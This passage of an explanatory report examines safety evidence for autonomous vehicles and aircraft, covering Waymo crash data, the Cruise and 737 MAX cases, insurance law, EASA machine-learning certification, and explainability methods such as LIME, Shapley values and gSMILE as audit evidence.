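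The second study, published in 2024, covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, compared with the 78 and 26 that the researchers expected from human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance for driverless cars, summarises how the results compare with two human baselines.

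| Human baseline | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers in the same areas | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance | 86% | 90% |

The second baseline matters because Waymo's cars are new. In a comparison with every car on the road, some of the apparent benefit of the software would come from better brakes and automatic emergency braking. The reductions hardly changed with this baseline. Two injury claims is a small number, but the 95 per cent upper bound for two events, about 6.3, is still about a quarter of the 26 expected.

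Insurance claims include many small collisions that never reach the police, and an insurer has looked into who was responsible. But some injury claims take years to settle, and people may be more willing to claim against a large company than against a neighbour. Waymo also supplied its own mileage and claims, its employees helped write the study, and Swiss Re was its research partner. None of this makes the result wrong, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, but the result is early and was not produced independently of Waymo.

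Waymo's crash analysis of September 2026 is more than ten times as large. In 271 million miles, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, or 82 per cent fewer, according to the company statement in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those two figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. The company also reports 95 per cent fewer serious crashes (Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026)). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, notes that Waymo had not previously expressed its record as crashes avoided, and that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists. "Crashes avoided" is an estimate that depends on how many crashes Waymo thinks human drivers would have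 had on the same streets.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. It covered roughly 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, so allowing for chance, Waymo's rate is between roughly 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles. The 68% reduction is smaller than the one Waymo reported, but the two studies counted different kinds of crash, so they do not conflict.

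Hughes (2026) is more sceptical in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, partly because crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Even so, the claims study, the crash analysis and the IIHS study all suggest that Waymo's cars crash considerably less often than human drivers.

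### The freeway closures of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from freeways. The DMV said three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

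The order covered only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all five operating areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept driving on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

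The 82 per cent figure could hardly have revealed this, because it averages over all of Waymo's driving. The company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the miles probably came from city streets. According to Fortune, Waymo also said that no collisions or injuries resulted from the incidents at the closures, and a count of crashes does not include cars that drive among road workers without hitting anyone.

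A safety case could have drawn attention to the problem, particularly through the claim that the company notices and corrects failures. Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to a restriction and to corrective steps by Waymo. When Waymo's cars entered closures again, the DMV had evidence that those steps had not worked. The DMV will keep the ban until Waymo shows that new steps work.

Insurers face the same difficulty whenever a fleet starts a new kind of driving, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* addresses it. Actuaries use "credibility" to mean the weight an insurer gives to a customer's own record relative to a broader benchmark. Suppose a fleet has had 0.3 claims per million miles in cities, and human drivers have 1.0 on freeways. An insurer that gave the city record a weight of 30 per cent would base its freeway price on an expected 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.0, or 0.79, claims per million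 miles. As freeway miles accumulated, the fleet's own freeway record would gradually replace the benchmark. Choosing the first weight is hard, and reading the safety case would help an underwriter do it.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was Waymo's main American competitor. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports about 64 crashes per million miles in Cruise's early driverless service in San Francisco, against 14 in Waymo's driverless pilot there. The Cruise figure is based on only about 17 crashes, most likely minor ones. The business ended, however, because of a single crash and the way the company reported it.

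On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

The car's records were good enough for Exponent, an engineering firm that examined them for Cruise, to reconstruct why the car had moved. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after a side impact instead of staying where it was. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and never classified them as part of a person or tracked them.

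Cruise's staff had the footage within hours. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its conduct, and published the firm's report in January 2024. According to the report, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met the DMV the next day. At meetings with regulators, Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video, but internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, because they were relying on the video to show it. The company's written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, and its statements to the press emphasised the human driver.

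The DMV gave a harsher account, saying that Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Its report is detailed and very critical of Cruise, although the firm had a reason to be lenient because Cruise had hired it.

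On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate criminal case that year, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

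PIP had deceived its auditor with false documents. Cruise's records were accurate and detailed, but the company controlled when and how regulators saw them. The UN regulation addresses part of this problem. The draft that Sidley describes requires the car to protect its recorded data against tampering and make them retrievable through an electronic interface, in standard formats. The manufacturer must also supply the information needed to interpret them. Investigators could then more easily work from the data instead of a video call, if the law gives them a right to the data.

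### Britain: the insurer pays first

Insurers may need such a right even more than regulators do. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured, who do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer or another driver.

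Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist and the insurer pays her £200,000. If the car failed to detect her because of a software fault, the insurer can try to recover that sum from the manufacturer. To do so, it has to establish what the sensors registered, what the software did and which version was running. The insurer, which has more money and expertise than the cyclist, takes on this long technical dispute in her place.

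Data also help to establish whether the car was driving itself, as it must have been for the rule to apply. This may make little difference to the cyclist, because ordinary motor insurance covers people injured by a careless driver. It matters more to the person in the driving seat, who can claim for injuries like any other victim if the car was driving itself, but whom compulsory motor insurance pays nothing for their own injuries if they were driving carelessly. The insurer can also refuse or reduce some claims if the policyholder knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, and only the update records are likely to prove that failure.

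The manufacturer usually holds these records, and it is also the company the insurer may want to sue. The Law Commissions, the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, addressed this problem in their 2022 report on automated vehicles. They recommended that companies keep the relevant data for 39 months, slightly longer than the usual three-year limit for bringing an injury claim, and share them with insurers when a fair decision on a claim requires it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a wider system of authorisation and licensing, but much of its detail depends on secondary legislation that the government had not completed as of July 2026, according to *UN Automated Driving Regulation* (Gardner, 2026). Gardner expects that the data recorders required by the UN regulation will be particularly relevant to insurers.

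An insurer that cannot get the data still has to pay the cyclist, but it may recover nothing from the manufacturer. It would then raise premiums to cover the loss, so car owners would pay for the manufacturer's mistakes and the manufacturer would have less reason to fix them.

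## Aircraft: delegated certification and machine learning that must be explainable

In American aviation, many of the people who check a new aircraft work for the company that designed it, so they already have the kind of records that British insurers may struggle to get from a car manufacturer after a crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises them to act on its behalf under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) scheme.

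### How the delegation works

For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers in industry, who reported to it directly. In 2005 it introduced Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a company to run a unit of its own employees who make findings for the FAA. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009.

The manufacturer of a new aircraft submits certification plans, which list the rules that apply to each part of the design and the tests or analyses that will show compliance. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and delegates the rest. For those, a unit member reviews the design team's evidence and, if it is good enough, approves it on the FAA's behalf. FAA staff audit the unit and examine some of its work. The FAA itself issues the type certificate, which approves the aircraft's design.

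A unit member, who relies on the manufacturer for a salary and a career, is more dependent on it than a notified body that collects fees. But a unit member also sees much more, and an engineer who works alongside the design team is harder to fool with false documents than the auditors who visited PIP. The arrangement therefore relies on unit members telling the FAA what they know, even when doing so delays their employer's product.

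### What MCAS did

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose was high, the engines tended to push it higher, and the control column felt lighter than the rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

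In the first design, MCAS activated only in steep, fast turns that airline pilots rarely make. It required both a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and a high g-force. It moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests showed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS, which could act again five seconds after the pilot corrected it.

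On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. A second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing 157. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

### The hazard classification

Aircraft designers classify each possible failure by its worst likely effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how much evidence the developer must produce for any software involved.

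| Class of failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A |

Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. It assumed pilots would notice the movement within seconds, counter it with the trim switches on the control column and, if necessary, cut power to the stabiliser motor. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor, because the rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

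The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, examined that assumption in September 2019. Boeing had tested it in a simulator by moving the stabiliser alone. On both accident flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column vibrate, which warns of a stall, and triggered airspeed and altitude alerts. The crews had to work out what was wrong amid these warnings, so Boeing had tested an easier problem than the one they faced.

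### What the FAA did not learn

Boeing had evidence against its assumption from a 2012 simulator test, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and described the result as catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, and none reported it to the FAA.

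The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the 2016 redesign, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing's technical pilots had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of these pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about the system. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

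An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete function, so an FAA engineer would have had to piece it together from several of them. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's unit members. In a 2016 survey that the House committee obtained, 39 per cent of the unit members who responded said they had perceived such pressure.

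FAA oversight was also thin, with about 45 staff supervising some 1,500 unit members at Boeing. According to the inspector general, the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans early in the project, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

Better information might not have been enough, though. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

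### The 2020 reform and the case for delegation

Congress kept ODA but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve unit members individually and assign them FAA advisers. Managers who interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before it delegates findings on a critical design feature, the FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react. This rule addresses the MCAS mistake most directly, because the system's hazard classification depended on such an assumption.

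Defenders of delegation point to the volume of specialist work. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing it all in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. The safety record also supports delegation. In the ten years before the Ethiopian crash, American passenger airlines had one passenger death in an accident, flying aircraft that the FAA had certified with help from manufacturers' staff. Better pilot training, air traffic control and incident reporting also contributed to that record. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that the FAA should improve it rather than replace it.

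That conclusion seems reasonable. The FAA could not hire thousands of engineers quickly, and many would have to come from Boeing. But delegation is safe only if the regulator makes the riskiest findings itself and takes back delegated ones when the design changes, and the FAA did neither with MCAS.

In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the 2020 Act found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that made retaliation against its members harder, but that managers could still influence members' pay and their ranking for furloughs. The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to resume some final safety approvals of individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA had taken over this work in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787.

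### Why requirement-to-code tracing fails for a neural network

MCAS was conventional software that did what its specification required. The fault was in the specification and the assumptions behind it, so checks on the code would not have found it. Such checks work well for showing that a conventional program does what its requirements specify and nothing else, but they cannot show this for machine learning.

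The standard for airborne software, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), requires the developer to break each system requirement into detailed software requirements, implement those in code, and record the links between them. A reviewer can then trace a requirement to its code and tests, or trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves. If the code serves no requirement, the developer has to justify or remove it.

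Testers then measure how much of the code their tests exercise. For example, a program might sound a warning if the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and its landing gear is up. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough: low with the gear up (warning), low with the gear down (no warning), and high with the gear up (no warning). Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

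A neural network multiplies its inputs by thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. It has no line of code for "low" or "gear up", and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that coverage testing also loses its value, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. One test can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage while showing almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs.

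### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an alternative, which it calls learning assurance, in a March 2024 concept paper. The developer gives evidence about the data, the training and the finished model's performance to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will work on inputs it was not trained on. The paper is guidance, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA already applies it to individual projects through special conditions.

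To certify a camera system that finds the runway during an approach, a company first defines the operating domain. This covers the distances, approach angles, weather and light in which the system will work, along with properties of the camera such as contrast and blur from vibration. The company then writes requirements for the data, including where each image comes from, how accurately people must mark the runway, and which conditions the images must represent.

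The company then divides the images into three sets, one to train the model, one to choose between versions, and one for the final test. In safety-related systems, the test set must not share any data with the other two. If the company changes the model because of a poor test result, it may need new test images, since it has used the old ones to improve the model.

Objective DM-07 requires the company to verify that the data meet these requirements. EASA suggests, among other methods, dividing each property of the operating domain into bands and counting the images in every combination. Six properties with five bands each give 15,625 combinations. An empty combination might show that the company has no images of a distant runway at dusk in snow. Ten properties would give almost 10 million combinations, most of them probably empty, so experts still have to judge which gaps matter. Some properties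 cannot be divided into bands. EASA notes, for example, that nobody can list every background that might appear in an image.

During training, the company records its settings and results, and it must show that it can reproduce the process. The model is then fixed, because EASA does not yet accept models that continue to learn in service. The company must also check that the model behaves the same after being converted to run on the aircraft's computer, which is usually much less powerful than the one that trained it.

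Objective LM-04 asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". These limit the gap between the model's error rate during development and its error rate in operation. One formula from statistical learning theory, which EASA gives as an example, puts the limit at

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training images, δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and d measures how complex a pattern the type of model can fit. Take a modest network with d = 10,000, a million images and δ = 5 per cent. The limit is then about 0.23. A model with a 2 per cent error rate in training could have a 25 per cent error rate in service without breaking it. Reducing the limit to one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose to use for neural networks.

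A large separate test set gives a much tighter limit, because the calculation no longer depends on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 test images are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true error rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured one. Objective LM-14 requires the company to verify its promised bounds on the test set and keep the evidence. But the images must be independent samples of the conditions the system will meet. Fifteen thousand consecutive video frames from one landing would not count, since they all show the same runway in the same weather.

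One percentage point is still a wide margin in aviation. An error on one image need not cause a failure, because the system can compare successive images or hand control back to the pilot. But if the whole system must fail less than once in 100,000 hours, showing this by the rule of three takes 300,000 hours of representative testing without a failure. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, it takes 3 billion hours. Testing alone cannot provide that evidence, and in conventional software, tracing requirements helps to fill the gap. EASA will therefore not initially accept machine learning at levels A and B. It will accept models that learn from unlabelled data only at level D, which covers minor failures.

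### Explanations for engineers, investigators and pilots

EASA divides explainability by who needs the explanation. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators want to know in detail how the model turned its inputs into an output, and they may have weeks to study it. Pilots need an explanation they can use in flight, often within seconds.

For engineers, the company must identify who needs explanations and choose methods that provide them. If the runway system sometimes fails at one airport, an engineer might use a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result, to see whether the model was relying on a nearby road. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative, which is wise because such maps can mislead. It also treats learning assurance as a precondition, since an explanation is little use unless someone has established that the model performs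 well. If the model remains partly opaque, the company must reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

Investigators depend on objective EXP-09, which requires a way to record and retrieve the data that explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the crew. For the runway system, suitable evidence would be a demonstration that recording starts automatically, no later than the system does. The record must preserve the order of inputs and outputs and capture any unexpected behaviour that might explain an accident. An airborne system needs a memory unit that survives a crash and holds its data for long periods without power. The company must also supply the tools and documents to decode the data.

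How much explanation pilots need depends on how much the system does. A display that highlights other aircraft only has to meet the existing rules on cockpit design. A system that recommends a diversion airport must also give reasons that are understandable, relevant, timely and valid, with the right amount of detail. "Longer runway, 20 minutes' more fuel on arrival" would help a crew decide, but a saliency map would not.

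FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, is meant to help crews compare options and notice uncertainty. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was one of ten finalists in an EASA competition in September 2026. The company says that crews can trace the system's reasoning and that the pilot still decides. A certifier would want to see crews use it under pressure, with several alarms sounding, because Boeing's mistake in its simulator tests was to leave out the other alarms.

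The runway system must also estimate its confidence in each output and detect when conditions fall outside its operating domain. A warning that the camera's view is not clear enough may make pilots trust the system less, which EASA accepts. The warning is useful because it tells pilots when to stop relying on the system.

### The American approach and the unfinished rules

The FAA has started with individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and chose it because a mistake would do little harm. The company described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA then agreed in writing on what evidence would show compliance, according to Bezzecchi and two colleagues. One of the three works for Collins, one for Leonardo and one for Airbus, and all three companies would save money if Europe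 and the United States accepted the same evidence.

The two regulators are working with industry on a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The FAA worries that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and doesn't cover the finished model enough. It wants evidence of properties such as the model's precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes in input. This also matters for delegation, because FAA staff can repeat a test of the finished model more easily than they can reconstruct months of data preparation at the manufacturer.

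The standard, ED-324, is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing the standard, planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a working group meeting on 7 December. Supporting guidance is due in June 2027.

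EASA's binding rules are at an early stage too. Its first formal proposal is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the AI Act, which applies to aviation through changes to EU aviation law, and contains general requirements for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reports that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the requirements to particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

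In June 2026 EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to more autonomous systems (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, and operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. The first edition of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, and regulators and industry have not agreed on what evidence would be enough at levels A and B.

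## Explanations of single decisions as audit evidence

When an AI system makes a costly mistake, investigators and insurers want to know why it produced that output. Certifiers may ask the same about a correct output, since a model can be right for a bad reason. Dehghani argues that explanations give verification and insurance bodies traceable evidence for audits, certificates and liability assessments. Dehghani's master's thesis develops gSMILE, a method that estimates how much each word of a prompt influenced a generative model's output.

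In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) make a similar case for science and engineering. They compare explanations to structural inspection and want certifiers to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They also warn that an explanation can create a false sense of understanding, so somebody has to validate it.

Explaining a single decision can reveal a fault that a test score does not show. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model was right on 94 per cent of the test posts, but an explanation of one prediction showed that the influential words included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those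 were about atheism. A certifier who saw only the test score would probably have passed the model.

### LIME

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) needs no access to a model's internals. It makes many altered copies of one input, for example by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a much simpler model, usually a weighted sum, to those results, with copies that resemble the original counting for more. The weights in the sum are the explanation, which makes LIME a form of feature attribution.

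Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the model under examination, L measures how badly g imitates f near the input x, and Ω penalises explanations that are too complicated to read. For a weighted sum, the first term is

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ lists the parts it keeps, and D is the distance between z and the original. The user sets σ, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

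Take hospital software that scores the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient has high blood lactate (finding A) and rapid breathing (finding B), and the software gives a risk of 0.70. With A alone it would give 0.30, with B alone 0.20, and with neither 0.10. If removing each finding halves a copy's weight, the best fit is about

risk = −0.03 + 0.40A + 0.30B

where A and B are 1 if the finding is present and 0 if not. If all four cases count equally, the contributions become 0.35 and 0.25. So the explanation depends on a setting that has nothing to do with the patient or the software. The first fit also gives a patient with neither finding a negative risk, which is impossible. The two findings reinforce each other, and a simple sum cannot represent that.

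Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation of this kind may not exist. Their example is a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No single patch of the image is responsible, so greying out patches cannot show why the model chose that label. Chest X-ray software that responded to the overall brightness of one hospital's images would pose the same problem.

Real inputs have too many parts for LIME to try every combination, so it samples combinations at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. An auditor can at least repeat the analysis with new samples and report how much the explanation changes.

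### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a model, they divide the difference between the actual output and a baseline output among the input features. Imagine adding the features one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which the output changes when that feature arrives:

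φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present.

With two findings, there are two orders. If A comes first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.30, a change of 0.20. If it comes second, it raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.70, a change of 0.50. A's value is the average, 0.35. For B, the changes are 0.10 and 0.40, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.70 and 0.10, which LIME does not guarantee.

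Treating an input as absent is difficult because the software requires a lactate value and a breathing rate. Whoever computes the explanation has to substitute other values, such as those of a healthy adult or those of a typical patient on the same ward, who may already be breathing fast.

| | "Absent" means a healthy adult's value | "Absent" means a typical value on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither finding | 0.10 | 0.20 |
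| Risk with A only | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Risk with B only | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Risk with both | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Shapley value of B | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The patient, the software and the output are the same in both columns, but the contribution of rapid breathing falls from 0.25 to 0.10. Both columns are correct. The first explains why this patient scores higher than a healthy adult, and the second explains why the patient scores higher than others on the ward. An auditor who receives only the two Shapley values cannot tell which comparison they describe, so the baseline must be recorded too.

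The number of combinations also doubles with each extra feature. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) discusses a bank's fraud detection model with 87 features, which would have about 10²⁶ combinations. The model is built from decision trees, and for such models a shortcut gives exact Shapley values in under 50 milliseconds, fast enough to explain each of the 4.2 million card payments the bank scores every day. For most other large models, the software has to approximate the values.

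### SMILE and gSMILE

SMILE (Aslansefat and colleagues, *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE*, 2023) keeps LIME's approach but measures closeness by comparing two distributions of values, where LIME uses an ordinary distance between two inputs. This should make the result less sensitive to small local fluctuations. One of SMILE's measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the values in one group must move to turn it into the other. Turning 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 3 and 4 means moving each value by 1, so the distance is 1. According to *Geo-SMILE* (2026), an adaptation for geographical data, SMILE's developers reported that it was more stable than LIME, harder to attack and closer to human intuition.

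Dehghani, whom Aslansefat supervised, extended the method to models that generate text or edit images, calling the result gSMILE. It drops different words from a prompt and runs the model on each shortened version. It measures how much each new output differs from the original, using the Wasserstein distance between numerical representations of their meaning. It then fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, giving more weight to prompts closer to the original. Words whose removal changes the output most get the highest scores, and a heat map displays the scores.

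All this works through the same interface that customers use, which is convenient for outside evaluators, who often have no other access. It is also slow, because the model has to answer dozens of prompts to explain one output. With 60 altered prompts, explaining one answer took two to just over six minutes, depending on the model.

### How gSMILE performed in its own tests

The thesis tests gSMILE on three language models that are now several generations old.

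| Test | GPT | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: how well the scores pick out expected keywords (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Stability: overlap after a meaningless change to the prompt (1 is identical) | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Consistency: standard deviation over ten identical runs | 0.005 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| Fidelity: R² with 32 altered prompts | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
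| Fidelity: R² with 256 altered prompts | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

To test accuracy, Dehghani labelled the important words in ten prompts and checked whether gSMILE scored them above the rest. A result of 0.88 means that a randomly chosen important word outscored a randomly chosen other word 88 per cent of the time. But the labels record what a person expected to matter. In the newsgroup example, a person would have labelled "Posting" unimportant, so a correct explanation of that model would have scored lower for highlighting it. An auditor looking for models that rely on the wrong things therefore needs a different test.

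The stability results are weak. Adding a few meaningless symbols to the end of a prompt should hardly affect the explanation, but the explanations with and without them had an overlap of only 0.44, roughly that of two five-word lists that share three words. Some of the change may be real, because the symbols may also have altered the model's behaviour, and the test cannot separate the two effects. The three image editors did better, at 0.85.

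Consistency was good, especially for GPT, but Dehghani measured both consistency and fidelity on a single prompt, "What is the meaning of life?" Fidelity is given as R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the simple weighted sum accounts for. (The first LIME fit for the sepsis patient has a weighted R² of 0.93, despite its negative risk.) With 32 altered prompts, gSMILE reached an R² of about 0.7. With 256, the weighted sum accounted for less than half of the variation in all three cases.

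The higher figure probably overstates the fit, because a sum with six word scores can match some chance variation when there are only 32 results. The prompt also has only 64 possible combinations of kept and dropped words, so the larger runs must have repeated some of them. Dehghani chose gSMILE's distance measure because it gave the highest R² on this prompt, so the prompt is a poor test of that choice.

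Results also vary by model. For one of the image editors, R² was 0.13 and the method identified keywords worse than chance. A good average score in a published test is therefore weak evidence that the explanation of a particular decision by another model is accurate. The auditor would have to repeat the tests on the system being audited. Dehghani also acknowledges that deleting words can garble a prompt and push the model into behaviour it would not normally show.

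gSMILE could still give an auditor useful leads. When Dehghani asked about the meaning of life from men's and from women's perspective, GPT tended to give more weight to "women" than to "men". That doesn't establish bias, but an auditor could follow it up by comparing the answers themselves. No verifier or insurer took part in the tests, so the claim that such bodies could rely on gSMILE's explanations remains a proposal.

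### Sanity checks and disagreements

Nobody has a set of known correct explanations to check others against. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, consider this a central obstacle to measuring the quality of explanations. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image models with random numbers. This destroys what the model has learned, so any explanation that depends on that learning should change completely. Some popular methods passed this test, but others produced maps that hardly changed, because they mostly traced edges in the picture. Anyone who has the weights can easily run the check. A failure is strong evidence against a method, though a pass rules out only one way the method could be wrong.

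Another test is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes as much as it should. For the sepsis patient, replacing the lactate value with a healthy one lowers the risk from 0.70 to 0.20, while replacing the breathing rate lowers it to 0.30, which supports ranking lactate first. But this test also needs a baseline, and Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which the choice of baseline or the order of removal affected the faithfulness score.

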